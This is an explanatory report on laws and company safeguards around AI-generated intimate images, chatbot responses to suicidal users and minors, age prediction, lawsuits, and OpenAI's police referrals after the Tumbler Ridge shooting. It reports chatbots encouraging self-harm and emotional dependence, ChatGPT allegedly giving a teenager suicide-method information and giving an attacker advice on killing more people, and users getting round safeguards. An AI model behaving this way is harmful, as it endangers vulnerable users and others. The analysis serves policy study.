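In the US, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made images that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. The Act also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this removal duty. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, so the duty was not yet in force when Grok's images spread.

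The removal duty applies to services that mainly provide a forum for what their users post, and to those that regularly publish or host intimate images without consent. It plainly covers X. It probably doesn't cover a standalone generator that sends each picture only to the user who asked for it, unless the generator also has a public gallery. A site built to undress people in photos might count as a regular publisher or host, but removal would help little because the user has already saved the picture.

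Suppose a boy uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate and posts it on a social network. Under the Take It Down Act, she can make the network remove it within two days. The Act gives her no similar right against the app, which can still be used to make more images of her.

The Act is easy to confuse with NCMEC's older Take It Down service, which helps people remove intimate images taken before they were 18. The service creates a hash of the image and shares it with platforms that take part voluntarily. It received more than 130,000 requests in 2025, according to NCMEC.

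### The EU's ban on "nudification" tools

The EU now bans the tool as well, under an AI Act amendment that took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio unless the person shown has explicitly consented to that particular use, and posting a holiday photo does not count as such consent.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the ban applies to a general-purpose tool without reasonable safeguards only if such images are both a foreseeable and a reproducible result. The ban would probably have applied to Grok as it worked in early January, at least where it showed people naked. It is less certain that it would cover pictures of people in bikinis, since it concerns "intimate parts" and sexually explicit activity. The US Act has a similar limit.

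An organisation that uses someone else's system breaks the ban only if it uses the system for this purpose. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes private individuals, so the boy in the example could be punished only under national criminal law. According to MLex, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed in June 2026 to extend the offences in that area to AI-generated child abuse material.

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says that victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. On the ban's first day, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep people from finding these apps. Going through the app stores makes sense because the apps' makers can be small, anonymous and outside Europe, where a fine of €35 million may never reach them. A day after the ban began,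 nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, and the Commission's draft guidelines on it are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

### Marking generated images

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act's duty to put machine-readable marks on generated content has also covered older systems, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. Separately, anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally must generally label it as one.

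Two common ways to mark a picture are content credentials and invisible watermarks. Content credentials are signed data attached to the file that record which tool made the picture. They can hold a lot of detail, but a screenshot removes them. An invisible watermark is a pattern in the pixels, which is more likely to survive copying but holds less information. Amazon uses both for its own image models. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer may be able to switch the marking off.

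Marking an image as AI-made does little for someone shown in a fake nude, because her classmates may know it is fake and share it anyway. Marks could be more useful to investigators of child abuse, who need to know quickly whether a picture shows a real child in danger. But the company that finds the picture has to tell them it is marked as AI-made. NCMEC's CyberTipline form has had a box for this since October 2023. By the end of 2025, companies had flagged just over 11,000 files as AI-made, while NCMEC's staff had identified more than 158,000.

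## Protecting minors and users in distress

A company's software has to recognise suicidal thoughts from what people write, because there is no list to match them against as there is for known abuse images. Some users say outright that they want to die, while others mention over several weeks that they have stopped sleeping and no longer see their friends. A ban would cut off people who need help, so most safeguards are meant to change the model's answer or involve another person.

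OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, so if the rate for suicidal planning or intent has stayed the same, about 1.5 million people a week have such conversations. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small changes in how it measures them could change the estimates a lot.

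These figures describe what users write and don't measure whether the chatbots' answers hurt them. In a survey of 3,466 US adolescents cited in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Nobody checked the conversations themselves, but the share is high enough to matter even if many respondents misread or misremembered what the chatbot wrote.

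### Crisis lines, parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with written guides that describe worrying conversations and how the model should answer. More than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal answers. The model should refuse to give instructions for suicide, show a local crisis line and encourage the user to contact someone they know. If a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts, it should take the fear seriously without agreeing that the belief is true. OpenAI also moves some of these conversations to its reasoning models, which it says apply safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025).

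Parents can link their OpenAI account to a teenager's. If OpenAI's software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification. The parent gets only the information needed to keep the teenager safe and can't read the conversations.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar option for adults, available since May 2026. A user nominates one adult, who must accept within a week. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them first. A small team then reviews the case. If the reviewers agree that it looks serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. OpenAI aims to finish these reviews within an hour. Even an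 hour is slow for someone in immediate danger, who would have to rely on the crisis line in the model's answer.

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and study features for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the model should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings. ChatGPT also reminds them to take breaks, and a parent with a linked account can set quiet hours. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that parents can also control voice mode, image generation and saved memories.

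Smaller companion services often have fewer safeguards. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* examined 25 chatbots and found that all 10 general assistants had a policy on self-harm content, but only 7 of the 15 companion chatbots did. Only 9 of the 25 had a procedure for verifying age.

### How age prediction works

Teen limits help only if the company knows which users are teenagers, and children can enter a false birth date. OpenAI therefore began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* says the model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active and how they use the service over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says it may also use the general topics they discuss. None of these signals is conclusive, since a nurse on a night shift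 and a teenager who can't sleep may both be writing at 2 a.m.

If the model predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT switches the account to the teen version and invites the user to verify their age. Adults can verify with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. An outside company, Persona, checks the selfie or ID and deletes it within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, and then stops predicting that user's age. An adult who doesn't want to verify can normally stay in the teen version.

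When the model mistakes a child for an adult, there is no email or prompt. A child who prefers the adult version has no reason to report the error.

OpenAI admits that its age prediction is "not perfect" but publishes no error rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so that rate would have left about 12 million in the adult version.

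No comparable figure exists for adults wrongly classed as minors. If a service with 100 million minors and 900 million adults missed 12% of the minors and misclassified 5% of the adults, its teen version would have 88 million minors and 45 million adults, so about a third of the teen version's users would be adults. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it would default to the under-18 version when it wasn't confident of someone's age.

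An independent test suggests that ChatGPT doesn't always switch minors to its teen version. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US advocacy group Common Sense Media, ran the test on accounts registered to adults, according to Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Over a week, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, but ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teen version. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT replied with remarks about what people are like "at 13" but kept the accounts in the adult version.

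A few test accounts are not enough to estimate an error rate, and the age-prediction system may need more than a week of activity to make a prediction. But a user who states their age is about the easiest case for it. At the end of October, OpenAI announced that it had strengthened the system, which now keeps checking new signals, and that it was limiting what teenagers can learn about weapons (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*).

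### What tests of the answers found

Chatbots now consistently recommend outside help when someone first mentions suicide. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down suggestions of outside help up to ten times, and then asked to change the subject. Every chatbot recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations it did so in its first reply.

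The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after a user first refused it. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01. The researchers tested two versions of each of five chatbots, and in every pair the newer version stopped sooner.

Persistence alone isn't obviously good, though. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The Claude models rarely mentioned outside help again after a refusal, but asked about the user's safety nearly every time. Suicide prevention courses teach people to find out why someone doesn't want help, but only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what stood in the way. Nepal and colleagues also found that the chatbots that gave up sooner more often presented themselves as the user's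 support. The researchers tested the models through an API without system prompts, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

Distress is harder to notice when users don't state it. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as cooking or replying to a friend, and gives five cues that are mild separately but worrying together. Three mental health support workers decided what a good response would be, from gently mentioning support to interrupting the task. The researchers compared two versions of the same conversation, one with all five cues in a single message and one with the cues spread over 21 messages.

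| Models | Met the standard, cues together | Met the standard, cues spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

The Claude models did best here, but in the other study they were among the quickest to stop mentioning outside help. A chatbot's ranking therefore depends heavily on which part of a crisis the test covers.

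OpenAI had acknowledged a different weakness of long conversations in August 2025, when it said that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as an exchange grows. A model might correctly give a crisis line at first but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. Two months later, OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. This is consistent with the poor result for GPT-5.5 because OpenAI's published chart for long conversations covers users who ask for self-harm instructions, and a model can refuse every such request yet fail to notice a user who never makes one.

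All of these scores also depend on who does the grading. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Three other support workers might have graded Peart's conversations differently, but that could hardly explain a fall from at least 26% to 6% or less.

The Youth AI Safety Institute used more than 4,000 prompts to test how ChatGPT answers teenagers before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. After the launch, the chatbot more often told teenagers to talk to a trusted adult, and it refused sexual roleplay. But it named a hotline in 23% of the answers that clinical reviewers thought should include a crisis resource, down from 33%. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop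 talking to me."

The parental alerts did worse. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that more than a dozen newly linked accounts produced no alerts, even though testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on them. The four alerts that arrived all came from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Fowler answers that OpenAI disclosed this delay of several hours only after the tests, and that alerts also failed well after the delay had passed. Even if OpenAI is right, the delay is a problem, since a parent may link the accounts because they are worried about their child that evening.

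Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates. This funding could make its ratings lenient, but the group rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

### What the lawsuits have settled

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with one of its characters. She claimed the company had designed the product to draw children into intense relationships without adequate safeguards. The company argued, among other things, that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment.

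In May 2025 the judge declined to rule at that stage that the output was protected speech. She also allowed product liability claims to proceed, as long as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. This matters because a plaintiff in a strict liability case must prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A missing age check is easy to classify as a defect in the app, but a chatbot's tendency to declare love fits that category less clearly, because users experience this design choice only through the chatbot's words.

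Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits by several families, as Peart and colleagues note, so no jury or appeals court tested the ruling. It remains one trial judge's early decision, which other courts may follow or ignore. As of October 2025, no court had decided whether Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts, covers text that a model writes.

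The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They claim that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI denies responsibility and said in its response that he had got around its safeguards and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those referrals are a weak defence by themselves, because a chatbot can refer someone to a crisis line in one reply and give harmful information in the next.

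In *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*, Washenko (2026) reported a further claim in June. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Fowler counts at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT fuelled delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide. In August 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic.

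The companies changed their products while these cases were pending. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued, and later added age prediction and trusted contacts. The lawsuits were probably one of several causes, since new state laws and a federal inquiry came in the same few months.

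### The duties and their status

| Measure | Status | Main effect on chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026; annual reports from July 2027 | Disclosure, a suicide protocol, and breaks for known minors |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | A suicide protocol and regular reminders that the companion is not human |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened in September 2025 | Companies must answer questions; no safeguards required |
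| UK Online Safety Act | Children's duties in force since July 2025 | One-to-one chatbots without search remain outside until ministers make regulations |
| Australia's codes | In force for companion chatbots since March 2026 | Keep sexual and self-harm material from children, with age checks where the risk is high |
| China's rules on human-like chatbots | Draft published in December 2025 | Human intervention in a suicide crisis; guardians' consent for minors |
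| EU KIDS Act | Proposed on 17 September 2026 | None yet; would limit chatbots that act as friends to minors |

SB 243 requires an operator to tell users that a companion chatbot is an AI if they could reasonably think it was human. The operator must also have and publish a protocol for keeping the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

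A court may eventually have to decide whether a company "knows" what a user has told its chatbot. In the institute's test, ChatGPT acknowledged that a user was 13, but OpenAI's system classed the account as an adult's.

From July 2027 operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because an operator whose chatbot shows a hotline to everyone who mentions a bad day will report more referrals than an operator whose chatbot recognises real danger. All 17 chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested gave a referral, so the count would not show how they differed after the first refusal.

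New York's law has a similar protocol, but its reminders also apply to adults. The companion must state that it isn't human when a conversation starts and at least every three hours after that. Peart and colleagues criticise both laws for covering only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The users in their scenarios, who reveal distress indirectly, might never trigger either law's duties.

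The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. The orders are part of a study, so they are not accusations of lawbreaking.

China's draft goes furthest in requiring human intervention. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The American laws require only a referral, which software can provide. The draft would also require providers to get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.

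In the EU, Article 28 of the DSA already requires online platforms to protect the privacy, safety and security of minors who can use them, unless the provider is a micro or small company. The Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on Article 28 in July 2025 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). But Article 28 applies only to online platforms, so it probably doesn't cover a teenager's private chats with ChatGPT.

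The proposed KIDS Act would cover "risky digital services and AI systems" (European Commission, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). It would ban children under 13 from having social media accounts and set further age limits for those under 15 (LaCasse, *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors (Euractiv, *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*). Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, so companies have no duties under it yet.

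### Earlier help, privacy and adults' freedom

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) states that the company puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. OpenAI conceded that asking for ID was "a privacy compromise for adults", as quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, but considered it worthwhile. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the annoyance of some adults who were wrongly placed in the teen version and had to hand over more personal details to correct the company's mistake.

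A company has reason to alert a parent or friend early, because a person in danger may not ask for help and a parent or friend can do things a chatbot can't. But it is hard to know when to step in. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. Software that reads only a chat log is unlikely to do much better, so a company that wants to miss few real cases will also alert many families needlessly.

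Alerts could also discourage people from talking at all. In a UK survey of 2,000 adults for the charity Mental Health UK, also cited by Peart and colleagues, 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health. About a quarter of those users said they did so partly because they were uncomfortable talking to friends or family. Two thirds found it beneficial, and 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis. However, 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide. These results are self-reported, but they suggest that a chatbot that drives worried users away would also do some harm.

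Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* questions whether safety and privacy have to conflict, and some design choices reduce the conflict. Users choose their trusted contact, who learns that self-harm came up but doesn't see the conversation. Teenagers don't have that choice because their alerts go to a linked parent, which could be dangerous if the parent is violent. OpenAI could reduce the risk by letting teenagers name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor.

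Age checks can also give adults more freedom, since a company that knows which users are adults can relax its rules for them. OpenAI planned to allow erotic chats for adults on this basis, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was not "the elected moral police of the world". Its wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, partly because they expected minors to get around the checks. OpenAI postponed the plan indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Decoder.

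Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep everyone under 18 off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. A ban would spare teenagers the chatbot's failures, but it would also deny them help with schoolwork and, for some, the only place where they talk about how they feel. It would also depend on the age prediction that failed in the institute's own test. To enforce it reliably, OpenAI would probably have to ask every adult for a selfie or an ID.

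## Threats of violence and referrals to the police

When a user seems likely to attack someone else, an AI company's main option is to tell the police. No general law in the US or Canada requires it to do so, and each company sets its own threshold for a referral. OpenAI's threshold came under scrutiny in February 2026, after someone whose account it had banned carried out a mass shooting in Canada.

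### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026 (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

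Staff disagreed about that decision. According to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, about a dozen employees reviewed the user's posts, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Mother Jones (2026) reports that some of them debated whether to notify the police, and that company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold.

The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users did not detect. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, and then five children and an educational assistant at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She injured 27 other people before killing herself. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and gave it to the police.

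The model's own safeguards apparently failed too. A later Mother Jones investigation of the chats found that the attacker had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months, and that the chatbot had given her specific advice on how to kill more people (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*).

In the letter, O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds that OpenAI's software uses to flag violence. ChatGPT would also direct users in distress to helplines in their country or region.

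### Old and new referral criteria

O’Leary also described looser criteria for referrals, which OpenAI repeated in its public policy of April 2026.

| | June 2025 | As described in February and April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | "Credible and imminent planning" | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| Target, means and timing | Apparently expected in the conversation | The user need not mention them |
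| Who judges hard cases | OpenAI's staff and leaders | OpenAI, with help from mental health and behavioural experts |
| Result for the Tumbler Ridge account | Ban | Ban and referral, according to O’Leary |

The main change is from looking for planning to assessing risk. Someone who keeps describing a massacre but never names a place or date may seem dangerous without showing any planning.

Both versions require the danger to be "imminent", but the attack came eight months after the ban. If OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account, as O'Leary says, it must be reading "imminent" quite loosely. This may be sensible, since people can think about an attack for a long time before they act, but it leaves outsiders unsure what the threshold is.

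O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months ago", so the work started before the shooting. The company could have reviewed its recent bans for violence under the new criteria, but the letter doesn't mention such a review.

### Apology and lawsuits

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

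Victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI that month, and survivors filed 30 more in early September, according to The New York Times (2026). The survivors argue that OpenAI should have notified the police when it closed the account.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. The province wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, and money for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care. According to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and no court has tested it.

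The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also says that OpenAI refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Her claim is compatible with O'Leary's statement that the company shared the second account with the police, who are investigating separately.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or a little over two a day. That is roughly one referral for every five million of ChatGPT's weekly users, who number about a billion.

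Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, or how many led to an arrest or a charge. It also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, which makes it hard to judge how much the new criteria changed its practice. They may have had a large effect if OpenAI made 20 referrals in the same quarter of 2025, but they had little effect if it made 190.

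Data on the outcomes of referrals would be even more useful than a baseline. OpenAI says the referrals are making "a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", but the number of referrals would be the same if the police had found nothing in 190 of the 200 cases. The company may not know the outcomes, because the police don't have to tell it. It could at least publish how often the police reported back and what they said.

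OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with a report on the second half of 2026. It has promised to include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans.

### Three referrals

OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim about disrupting plots. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo who is accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, according to the report that Rijo summarises. The police held him for 54 days. He was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

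His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only the man's own messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were left out, the investigators lacked important evidence. The replies could show whether the chatbot had encouraged him, or whether the two were writing a story together. They could also strengthen the case against him.

This referral is probably not one of the 200. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days, so he was arrested around 20 June, and OpenAI must have contacted the FBI before the third quarter began.

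OpenAI's other example is a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, which the local television station WPBF covered. Cyberstalking can be terrifying and lead to violence, but it differs from a planned massacre, so a single total for both is a poor measure of how many attacks OpenAI may have helped to prevent.

Anthropic also refers users to the police. In Bonita Springs, Florida, a woman allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and told the police. The woman is charged with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony, and Wilkins reports no conviction.

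According to the sheriff, she admitted to using Claude like a "diary". This could matter in court, because Florida's law on written threats covers messages sent in a way that lets another person see them. The prosecution can argue that Anthropic's staff could and did read the chat. The defence can argue that she thought she was writing to a machine, and that the sheriff's office learned of the threat only because Anthropic passed it on.

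### The restrictions of October 2026

Along with the referral figure, OpenAI announced new limits on ChatGPT's answers. The model will give users of all ages less detail about past mass attacks and the attackers, even where the information is available elsewhere online. The company is restricting reconstructions of attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The limits apply whatever the user's reason for asking, so they will also affect historians, journalists and people who plan school security.

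Other limits depend on the user. If someone's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information the person could misuse. OpenAI is working to apply the stricter limits to everyone it predicts is under 18, even without warning signs. For these users, ChatGPT will provide less information about weapons and security systems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026).

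ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when a user seems to be fixating on violence. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such chats. The Tumbler Ridge attacker got around a full ban by opening another account, so a pause is unlikely to stop a determined person, though it may do more for someone who calms down by the next day.

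### What US law allows

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars communication services from giving the contents of users' messages to the government without legal process. It makes an exception if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure "without delay". Van Dort notes that neither this Act nor any other US law requires providers to report credible threats. Canadian privacy law likewise allows disclosure in an emergency without requiring it, so OpenAI broke neither country's law when it did not report the Tumbler Ridge account.

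The words "without delay" may help explain why OpenAI's criteria mention imminence. The exception clearly covers a user who says he is driving to his ex-wife's house with a gun. It is harder to apply to someone who has written about shootings for weeks and given no date. If OpenAI loosens its criteria, more of its referrals will depend on a broad reading of the exception. The good-faith test gives the company some protection, because it depends on what the provider believed, not on whether the danger was real.

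The police can also ask for data in an emergency, and the company can decline. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 10 emergency requests from authorities and disclosed data in response to one. In the first half of 2026, it received 28. These requests are separate from the 200 referrals, which OpenAI made on its own initiative.

### Therapists and the duty to warn

In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante contrasts AI companies with banks, which must report suspected money laundering, and with health professionals, who have a duty to report when a patient seriously threatens someone.

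The best-known duty of this kind comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A student had told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim, calling the police, or both.

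Other states have since adopted different rules, and some permit therapists to give a warning but do not require it. California's statute now focuses on serious threats against victims whom the therapist can reasonably identify. A user who fantasises about shooting strangers might therefore not trigger even a therapist's duty.

A therapist has also met the patient, can ask questions, and is trained to judge risk. An OpenAI reviewer has a transcript and may not know the user's real name. But the transcript can cover months of conversation, and the user may have told the chatbot things they would hide from a therapist.

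US law doesn't normally make people responsible for preventing a stranger's crime, but the duty in *Tarasoff* rested on the special relationship between therapist and patient. Because British Columbia sued in California, a judge there may have to decide whether a chatbot company's relationship with its users is close enough to create a similar duty. The plaintiffs can avoid part of this problem if they prove that ChatGPT's answers helped the attacker, because the company would then have contributed to the harm rather than only failing to report the attacker.

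### The European duty to report

EU law does impose a general duty to report threats. Article 18 of the DSA applies when a hosting service learns of information that makes it suspect that a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The service must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. The duty covers hosting services of any size, although Van Dort describes it as a duty of large online platforms.

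ChatGPT probably counts as a hosting service for its users' messages. If so, OpenAI has a lower threshold for referring users in the EU to the police than its April policy suggests. Article 18 requires only a suspicion that a crime is likely, and it doesn't say that the crime must be imminent. If the Tumbler Ridge attacker had lived in France, OpenAI might have been legally required to call the police, as some of its reviewers wanted to do.

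Article 18 doesn't require a company to search for threats, and it leaves open when a company "becomes aware" of one. A reviewer who reads a murder plan is clearly aware of it, but OpenAI is less clearly aware of every conversation its software flags, particularly when so many flags are false. This gives companies an incentive to employ fewer reviewers, because they would then learn of fewer threats and have fewer to report.

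### Canada's bill

In February, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* urged Canada to bring consumer chatbots under a planned online safety law. The government introduced Bill C-34, which covers them, on 10 June 2026. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that it would create a Digital Safety Commission and allow fines of up to 5% of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. After its introduction, the bill needed two more readings in the House of Commons and three in the Senate. Regulations would then have to set many details, including how many users a service must have for the law to apply.

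Under section 51, published by the Parliament of Canada, a chatbot would have to interrupt a conversation if the user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and then direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a human. The same rule would apply to users who talk about suicide or self-harm.

The bill would not require a company to tell the police about a dangerous user. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, operators would have to publish a safety plan that describes any protocols they have for referring serious risks to the police and gives data on how often they make such referrals. The bill's wording for social media services refers to criteria and processes "if any", so a company without any could apparently comply by saying it has none.

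These plans would still fill some of the gaps in OpenAI's figure. A social media service would have to state how many notifications it made and to which agencies. It would describe the circumstances to the Commission but leave them out of the public version, partly to protect investigations. If chatbot companies had to report the same details, Canadians could see how many referrals went to their own police.

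Sharma said the legislation was urgently needed but fell short of what British Columbia wanted, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Other critics think it goes too far. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that users will censor themselves and that the crisis services in section 51 could include the police. The worry about the police seems overstated, because section 51 only directs the user to a service and does not require the company to send the conversation there.

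### Should companies have to report threats?

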